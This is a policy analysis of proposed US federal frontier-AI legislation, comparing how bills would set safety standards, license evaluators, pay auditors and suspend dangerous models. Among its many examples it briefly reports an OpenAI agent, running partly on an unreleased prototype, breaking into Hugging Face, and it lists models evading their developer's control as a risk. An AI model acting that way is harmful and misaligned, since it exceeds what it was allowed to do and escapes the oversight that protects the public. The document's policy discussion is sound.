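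SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as an acceptable substitute for the state's own requirements. A developer that chooses this option and then falls short of the guidance breaks California law, so the state could enforce guidance that the federal government cannot.

Governments can also write standards into their contracts. For example, defense contracts require contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet NIST's security requirements. A contractor that knowingly lies about meeting them to get paid may owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

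An agency can often add such terms without a new statute, but the terms bind only companies that want the agency's business. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026. While the ban was in force, the Pentagon could hardly use new contracts to make Anthropic's models safer.

Section 4 of the original FRONTIER Act takes a looser approach, requiring an explanation of how a safety framework incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. Because the bill names no particular standard, this requirement could cover new practices without an amendment.

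But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so "industry" practice may just be what those companies do. The companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set best practices, Eastland reports. A developer might then comply with section 4 by following advice it had helped write. The bill asks for information about how a developer incorporates widely accepted practices, so a developer could also respond by explaining that none existed yet.

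Courts have sometimes refused to let an industry define its own duties. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The words "widely-accepted" in section 4 would make such a ruling harder, because a precaution that most developers had neglected wouldn't count.

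### How the law regulates car crashes

Car safety rules, for example, are divided between a statute and regulations. In 1966 Congress passed a statute requiring the Department of Transportation to write safety standards for cars. Each standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be "stated in objective terms". Congress left the department to decide how hard a driver's head could safely hit something.

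The department's regulation on frontal crashes supplies those details. Testers drive a car into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour with instrumented dummies in the front seats. For a dummy the size of an average man, the regulation limits chest compression to 63 millimeters and a head injury score to 700. To calculate the score, testers take the head's average acceleration over a period of up to 15 milliseconds, raise it to the power of 2.5, multiply by the length of the period in seconds, and keep the highest result. An average of 70 times the force of gravity over the full 15 milliseconds gives a passing score of about 615, while an average of 75 gives a failing score of about 731.

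In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court found that the department's test dummy specification wasn't precise enough to be "objective," because two dummies could both meet it and give different results in the same crash. The department had to specify the dummy more precisely before it could enforce the requirement.

Objective tests let carmakers find out whether a car complies before they sell it. Carmakers certify their own cars, and the government buys some to check. But an agency that can act only on what it can measure may have to leave a known danger unregulated while it works out how to measure it.

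Car regulation was also slow. The department first ordered carmakers to install automatic crash protection in 1970, but lawsuits and changes of government repeatedly delayed the requirement. The Reagan administration scrapped a later version in 1981, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the administration hadn't given adequate reasons. In 1991 Congress passed a statute that specifically required airbags.

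AI has no agreed equivalent of a crash test, so a regulator that had to state its requirements in objective terms might not be able to write many. The original FRONTIER Act doesn't require objective terms, so the under secretary could act sooner, but developers would know less in advance about what counts as passing.

### Precise rules and open-ended standards

Lawyers also use the word "standard" in a sense nearly opposite to the engineer's. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares a law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a law against driving at an excessive speed. The speed limit is a *rule* because lawmakers decide what it forbids before anyone drives, while the ban on excessive speed is an *open-ended standard* because a court decides what it means after someone has driven.

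Kaplow argues that a good rule takes lawmakers more research to write than an open-ended standard, but is easier for people to follow. Under a standard, drivers have to guess what the law requires, and courts have to work out what it means in each case. Rules are therefore worth the extra research when similar situations come up often, as they do on roads. When situations are rare and varied, it can take less work to decide each one as it arises.

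Frontier AI has few developers and its models change quickly, which favors an open-ended standard. But courts usually interpret such a standard only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for the victims of a catastrophe. A developer might also be unable to pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it should.

The original FRONTIER Act contains both kinds of law. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is a precise rule. Its central test, whether the largest developers have achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", is open-ended. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

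Two honest assessors could easily disagree about that. Suppose they both think a model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which is an expected toll of 100 deaths. One might approve the model because they expect it to save thousands of lives through medical research. The other might doubt those benefits, or think that deaths in a single disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths. Still, the bill would have an IVO make this judgment at least once every six months, instead of leaving it to a court after a disaster.

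### Design, performance or management

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer offer another way to sort requirements in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A design requirement tells a company which equipment or method to use, such as an airbag. A performance requirement sets a result, such as a maximum head injury score, and lets the company decide how to meet it. A management requirement obliges the company to study its own risks, write a plan to address them and follow it.

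Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best choice depends on how similar companies are and how easily the government can measure results. If one method suits every company, the government can require it. If the government can measure results easily, it can set a target. When neither is true, a management requirement may be the best option, because companies know more about their own risks than the government does. For instance, food safety rules require meat and seafood processors to identify where contamination could happen and monitor those points.

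Frontier AI fits that last description fairly well, which helps explain why the state laws and the original FRONTIER Act rely heavily on safety frameworks. The SAFE AI Act would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could, under the Act, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing models. It could also require them to keep specified levels of human oversight.

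| Requirement | Where it comes from | Type | Precise or open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head injury score of 700 or less | Car safety regulation | Performance | Precise |
| Airbags in new cars | 1991 statute | Design | Precise |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | State laws; original FRONTIER Act | Management | Mostly open-ended |
| Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Original FRONTIER Act | Performance | Open-ended |
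| A limit on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI Act | Performance | Precise if it is a number that CAISI can measure |
| A limit on inputs such as computing power | SAFE AI Act | Design | Precise if it is a number |
| A specified level of human oversight | SAFE AI Act | Design | Depends on how CAISI specifies it |

The weakness of a management requirement is that a company can write a poor plan and follow it perfectly. King compares checking a plan to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see whether the essay is complete but needs much longer to judge its argument. Under the original FRONTIER Act, large developers' plans would be checked only for completeness, while an IVO would judge whether the very largest developers' plans were adequate.

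Management requirements can work, at least for a while. In a 2007 paper, the economist Lori Bennear studied state laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. She found that these factories cut their toxic releases by more than other factories did, but that the effect faded after about six years. The effect of AI safety frameworks could fade too if developers came to treat the yearly review as paperwork.

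### How much each bill leaves to an agency

The original FRONTIER Act leaves a great deal to the new under secretary, who would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations. They would cover:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks
- licensing and oversight of IVOs
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger further duties

For each one, the under secretary would have to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain the final decision. The Government Accountability Office found that this process takes four years on average, so half a year is very little time for a new office to complete it three times.

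If the deadlines were missed, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after the bill became law, but they would have no federal minimums to meet. Assessments by IVOs would not start, because that duty begins at least a year after the under secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, and the under secretary could not license any without licensing rules. Someone could sue over a missed deadline, but an unwilling administration could still cause a long delay.

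A developer that violates section 4 could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so publishing a framework 90 days late could cost up to $90 million. However, the power to set minimum requirements is in section 3, and section 4 doesn't expressly tell developers to meet those minimums. The government could argue that section 4 implies this duty. A developer whose framework covered every item in section 4, but some of them badly, could reply that it hadn't violated any provision that carries a fine. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one clause.

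Bullock calls the bill's rulemaking powers "very strong", while Hashim and colleagues say the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. These descriptions are compatible because, in the original bill at least, the under secretary would write detailed rules about documents and assessors but wouldn't directly decide what makes a model safe enough.

King thinks this is one of the bill's best features. He would rather have licensed experts make the technical decisions. He argues that technical criteria that suit today's models will soon be wrong or irrelevant, and that the model may stop being the right thing to regulate if most of the danger comes from how people customize it. His argument is strong against putting test scores in a statute but weaker against letting an agency set them, because an agency can change a regulation without going back to Congress.

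The SAFE AI Act would give that job to the government. Hashim and colleagues say that CAISI's power over capability growth would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But the text they quote would have companies "specify" their own limits, so how strong this power is may depend on whether CAISI can reject limits that are too loose.

The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is longer than the 14 months since California passed the first state frontier law. With a shorter wait, the measures would apply to current models sooner, but CAISI might have to write its standards before it knew how to measure what they covered.

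The MONITOR Act relies more on individual decisions. Under a licensing system, an agency can refuse a particular model without first writing a rule that covers every model. The agency can then respond to dangers nobody predicted, but it is also easier for officials to treat a company they dislike more harshly than its rivals.

That possibility seems to have shaped the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the fall. According to Hashim, the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and evaluators would certify themselves. The draft would also preempt the three state frontier laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

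Bullock offered a partial defense, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces. He said that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit an agency's powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. He noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers. Anthropic has good reason to worry about this after its treatment in February and June.

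But without the power to write rules, an agency can't respond to new risks. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, said a bill that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Congress could limit abuse by requiring the agency to apply the same rules to every developer.

The draft was also more restrictive than Anthropic's earlier proposals. Anthropic wrote in its June framework for legislation that agency rulemaking could help keep implementation guidance current as frontier AI advanced. King recalls that in 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, with Gillian Hadfield, proposed "regulatory markets," in which the government would set objectives and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them. The October draft kept the private evaluators but dropped the licensing.

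Anthropic has since promised changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the company was preparing proposals on requirements for evaluators and would make it clearer that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Amodei's principles of 30 November go further, with safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. Such standards would be very hard to run unless an agency had the power to update them.

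### What the courts would allow

An agency can write only the rules that its statute authorizes, and courts have become less willing to accept the agency's reading of that statute. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. In that case, herring fishers objected to paying for federal observers on their boats. The statute allowed regulators to require the observers but was unclear about who should pay for them.

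Congress can still give an agency discretion, as the Court acknowledged, but the wording of the statute now matters more. The original FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks. It also requires each framework to identify the risk thresholds "utilized by" the developer. If the under secretary ordered every developer to use the same threshold for help with biological weapons, a developer could argue that the bill leaves thresholds to the companies. Before 2024 the agency would probably have won if its interpretation was reasonable, but now it would have to persuade a judge that its interpretation was the best one.

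The Supreme Court also expects clear authorization when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't use a general clause in the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity away from coal. An agency that tried to limit the growth of AI capabilities under a vague safety mandate would probably have the same problem. The SAFE AI Act explicitly mentions such limits, which should make them easier to defend.

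Congress must also give an agency some principle to guide its decisions, though the Court rarely strikes down a law for lacking one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, and accepted that a private company could help run it because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. This suggests that a law could rely on IVOs as long as the government supervises them. Letting an industry group write binding rules that no official could reject would be riskier.

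### Europe's late standards

The European Union has already tried passing an AI law first and filling in the technical details later. Its AI Act covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and private European standards bodies were supposed to write *harmonized standards* for these uses. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but if they do, authorities presume they comply with the parts of the law that the standards cover.

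The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. Companies' new duties were due to start in August 2026, and the documents meant to explain how to comply might not have been ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until as late as December 2027 for many uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Private committees that lawmakers don't control could therefore delay the law.

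For the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU used a voluntary Code of Practice instead. The AI Act gives developers of these models four extra duties, on model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded. Independent experts drafted the Code to explain how to meet them and published it in July 2025, about two months late.

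Incident reporting is an example of what the Code adds. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives them two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms.

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way, and it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't comply. This gives companies a much stronger reason to follow the Code than the White House accord gives its signatories.

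The Code is also stricter than the Act in places. The Act makes outside evaluation optional, but the Code requires it unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. Industry complained that this exceeded the law. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

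The EU also had a fallback, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the experts hadn't produced an adequate Code by August 2025. The original FRONTIER Act has no such fallback if the under secretary misses the 180-day deadlines. Congress could add one by writing temporary minimum requirements into the statute, to apply until the regulations are ready.

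## Who should check AI companies and be able to stop a model?

Overseeing an AI company involves the power to examine its records, systems and staff, the power to judge whether it meets its legal duties, and the power to stop a model by blocking its release or ordering the company to shut it down. Congress can give all three powers to one agency or divide them. The choice matters because an examiner who finds a dangerous model can't do much if nobody has the power to stop it.

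In September 2026, ARI (2026), Encode, Consumer Reports and other groups asked Senate leaders to require independent audits and to have the government, instead of the companies, set safety standards. Five proposals would divide this work differently.

| Proposal | Who examines | Who judges | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FRONTIER Act | An auditor that the developer hires; for the very largest developers, also a licensed IVO | The auditor judges whether the developer follows its safety plan, and the IVO whether its safeguards are adequate | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
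| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The government, before release | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Department, using government-set standards | The commerce secretary |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA | The government, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations or the deadline passes |
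| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | The evaluators, and then a federal judge | The judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

In a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a developer has to wait for the government's approval. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November, would also make developers wait, but with a time limit. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but it could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

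If the reviewers had too few staff, a licensing system would therefore tend to delay safe models along with dangerous ones, while Gottheimer's bill would let dangerous ones through.

Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing because private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. That argument is good for tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons. But the NSA specializes in codes and hacking, and its reviews would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it would need a lot of help from other agencies.

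Some proposals would license more than the riskiest releases. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that every frontier model should need a license, based on an audit by an approved independent body. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license the companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, in which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and would have to renew it every ten years. A charter would let the government act against a company with a long record of carelessness, but a review every ten years would be little use for checking a new model. Having Congress vote on charters would also encourage the largest companies to lobby for their own approval.

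Checking models just before release can also be too late. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July ran partly on an unreleased internal prototype. Hashim and colleagues describe tests in the SAFE AI Act that would take place before a model is used internally. Those tests might be early enough to catch a model like that prototype.

### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

The original FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. The very largest developers would also hire an IVO to assess whether the framework and their other safeguards were good enough, using the bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk.

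To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan to the under secretary describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The House bill also requires the under secretary to revoke the license if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't make. This exception is one of the bill's better ideas because it gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing.

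The developer must give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and can impose only security rules that are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The yearly auditors would have a harder job, because a developer could stop them from taking notes or copying documents.

An IVO sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that would be enough.

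But the bill lists no fine for a developer that declines to follow the recommendations. It requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, though it attaches no penalty to those rules. Bullock asked for clarity on this point in June, and the July bill only partly provides it.

Stronger powers apply if an IVO decides that a model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk. The IVO must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but doesn't have to. The secretary can also act without any warning from an IVO. The longest timetable for a first order would be:

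- Day 0: The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. Normally the developer must first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
- Day 10: The developer's last chance to request a hearing.
- Day 40: The deadline for the secretary's decision, 30 days after the request.
- Day 45: The provisional order expires unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires a written finding that the risk is imminent and the facts behind it.
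- Day 135: The final order expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time but has to make a new finding each time.

Anyone who breaks an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

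At the hearing, the secretary has to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. However, the secretary also decides the outcome and can choose the officer who runs the hearing. The developer can't challenge the order in court until it becomes final, except by arguing that the law is unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order run out, no court could review whether it had been justified, even though the developer might have lost up to 45 days of business. The secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

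After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The model would stay suspended in the meantime unless the judge decided otherwise. The judge could overturn the order only if it was unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". This standard is fairly easy for the government to meet, because a judge who thinks the secretary was probably wrong can still find the decision reasonable.

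The emergency power is therefore strong but narrow. It doesn't cover a model that has poor safeguards but poses no imminent danger, even if the IVO has repeatedly criticized it in reports. It also depends on one political appointee, the secretary, being willing to use it. The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need their agreement, and appoints them anyway.

### How the government stopped two models in June

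The Trump administration has already stopped models without any of these procedures. In March it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the executive order of 2 June kept government review voluntary and cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier version to 30.

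Emma Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, had warned in May that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. The consequences turned out to come from a different law, the export controls that the government used against Anthropic on 12 June. They barred even foreign nationals living in the United States from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

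OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. In August five Democratic senators, including Schiff, called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a process set by statute. They worried that customers who couldn't rely on American models would switch to Chinese ones, MeriTalk reports. The White House had reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework by then but hadn't made the contents public.

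Under the original FRONTIER Act, the government would have had to give Anthropic a written explanation and, if the company asked, a hearing. But Anthropic was without the models for only 19 days, so the episode could have ended before the hearing did. The main protection would have been the clause that makes emergency orders the "exclusive means" of dealing with an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could probably get around that clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping valuable technology away from a foreign rival.

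The administration has also considered something more formal. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it might set up a watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. Brokers fund that body, so it doesn't depend on Congress for money, but an AI version would have only a handful of members, each with a lot of influence.

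### Anthropic's draft and the argument over judges

Anthropic's leaked October draft would make it harder for the government to do what it did in June. The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to stop a model, and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. CNA reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

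Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would therefore have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to stop, probably after hearing experts from both sides disagree. The model could keep running until the judge ruled. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would instead ask whether the secretary's decision was reasonable.

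The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own fitness. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO decides the risk exists, which could be weeks earlier.

Critics objected to nearly all of this. Bullock warned, as he had about the Illinois audits, that examiners would compete to go easiest on their clients. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft directs the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model running. Hashim added that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so it might leave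 fewer ways to stop one than existing law does.

Cimino replied for Anthropic that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard it against abuse, but he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the draft to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. He also said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the evaluator likely to be easiest on it.

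If a federal inspector finds an imminent danger in a factory, the Labor Department needs a court order to close it. A judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the employer first. In mines, federal inspectors can order workers out of a dangerous area immediately. Mowshowitz thinks AI needs something closer to the rule for mines, because a mistake could be permanent and a developer can argue its case after the model is offline.

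It isn't clear how much the draft would have protected Anthropic from another episode like the one in June. CNA reports the draft prohibits every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model, while Cimino said it wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. Both could be true if the prohibition covers only suspensions over catastrophic risk, as the one in the FRONTIER Act does. In that case, the draft would weaken the procedure designed for dangerous models and leave officials free to use export controls again.

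There is still a good case for limiting what officials can do on their own, as Bullock recognized in his partial defense of the draft. An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so to win concessions unrelated to safety, and the company might give in without outsiders finding out. In the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Bullock also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in places, such as evaluators' access to information.

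But Congress could let the secretary suspend a model immediately, before a judge rules, and require a judge to confirm the order within, say, 14 days. That is how long a federal court's temporary restraining order usually lasts when the other side hasn't had notice. Officials could then act as fast as under the FRONTIER Act, and the company would get a hearing before someone other than the official who suspended its model. Anthropic may accept more government power now, since Amodei's later principles would let the authorities block a model during training.

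### Can a company pay its own auditor?

Both the original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let the developer choose who examines it. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to tie the yearly auditor's pay to the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It has no such payment rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the under secretary's regulations. Even an auditor paid a flat fee has a reason to keep the developer happy if it wants to be hired again the next year.

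The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the western Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013). State rules already required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution and report it to the regulator.

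The researchers left about half of the plants under the existing system. For the rest, they changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose its own.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
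- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers measured the smoke independently and found that 59% did. Many auditors had reported numbers just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

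This is unusually strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them. The researchers assigned plants at random, so the difference can't be because cleaner plants chose more honest auditors. But they introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most, and a law that copied only the central fund might achieve much less.

The result is harder to apply to AI than to pollution. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's smoke to find out whether the auditor lied. Nobody can check an IVO's opinion that a model's safeguards are adequate in the same way, so the government couldn't easily pay IVOs for accuracy. An honest IVO could also be wrong. The Gujarat reforms made auditors report what they had measured, but such reforms wouldn't help evaluators who didn't know what to measure.

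The lesson applies better to factual questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it said it ran, reported every incident, and included the bad results. A second examiner can check all of these, and the original FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If the under secretary ordered these assessments at random and fairly often, they would work much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

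Random assignment would be harder with only a few developers and perhaps a few qualified IVOs. An evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work, so changing evaluators frequently would waste a lot of effort. But the government could still make the first assignment and fix its length. IVOs could be paid from a central fund, with developers contributing in proportion to their size. The industry would still bear the cost, but an IVO would no longer have a reason to please a particular client.

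Plants in Gujarat also had a reason to act on the reports, because the regulator could shut down the worst polluters. The FRONTIER Act sets no fine for ignoring an IVO, which would weaken the effect of even an honest report.

Financial auditing offers a less drastic model. Companies in the United States still pay their own auditors, but a 2002 law passed after the Enron accounting fraud created a board to inspect audit firms, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and required lead audit partners to rotate every five years. Congress could adopt similar rules for AI quickly, but accounting also has detailed standards that let inspectors recognize a bad audit.

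### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have voluntarily begun giving outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

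An evaluator who works inside a company can see what an auditor who visits twice a year would miss, such as a test the company quietly dropped or a warning managers ignored. This matters more as companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else has seen them. In a comment that Lori Trahan's office published, Anton Leicht praised outside evaluation partly because it would give insight into these internal uses.

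But these arrangements are voluntary. A developer that disliked a report could let the agreement lapse, and an evaluator who knows this may be more cautious about what to publish. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and said the law should require them everywhere.

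The SAFE AI Act would do this with government employees. They wouldn't depend on a developer for their access or pay, and the government could give them security clearances. They might still adopt the company's views after a year in its offices, or hope for a job there. They would also answer to the Commerce Department, so a developer would have more reason to fear political interference from them than from METR.

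The White House accord relies on auditors that the companies are to hire by 31 December. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards for them to check. Having the auditors help write the standards would reduce this problem, but they would then be judging their own work.

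### CAISI's staff and budget

The SAFE AI Act would give much of the work to CAISI, a small organization without a secure legal basis. The executive branch created it, and Congress has never formally authorized it, so a commerce secretary could reorganize it again. Hatheway reports that industry sources told the New York Times the administration had "sidelined" CAISI.

For fiscal year 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI institute in 2023. If CAISI placed six evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, inside each of the five developers that have testing agreements with it, it would need 30 evaluators. At an assumed $300,000 each in annual pay and overheads, they would cost $9 million a year. That would leave $1 million of a $10 million budget for computing power,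 secure facilities and staff to write standards.

The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would be enough for a serious testing program, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorization only permits spending.

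Hiring could be harder than funding. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models already work for the companies that build them. IVOs could pay more than the government, but they would recruit from the same small group, and the FRONTIER Act's requirement of independence from the industry might rule out some of the best candidates.

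These shortages affect every proposal in the table. IVOs would spare the government much of the testing, but the under secretary would still need people who could tell a good assessment from a bad one. Anthropic's draft would need the fewest officials to supervise evaluators, but the Commerce Department would have to build a technical case strong enough to persuade a judge, possibly within days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for relying on certified assessors and testing methods that don't exist yet and would take years to develop.

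The original FRONTIER Act authorizes no money for the under secretary's office. It charges large developers a fee, but only enough to pay for the register of their names and owners. Congress could extend the fee to cover licensing, extra assessments and technical staff. The cost would be small for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI, and the regulator would depend less on the yearly budget.

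## Which companies and which harms would a federal requirement cover?

The more companies and incidents a law covers, the more officials its regulator needs. The definitions in the original FRONTIER Act determine which companies and incidents it covers. A developer has no duties under the bill if all its models fall below a computing threshold, however dangerous those models are.

### Three tiers of developer

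The bill sorts developers by the computing power they use in training and by how much money they earn and spend.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
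| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire an IVO |

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives adds up revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes a company's affiliates. To enter the second tier, a developer needs both average revenue of only about $17 million a year and average AI spending of about $333 million a year.

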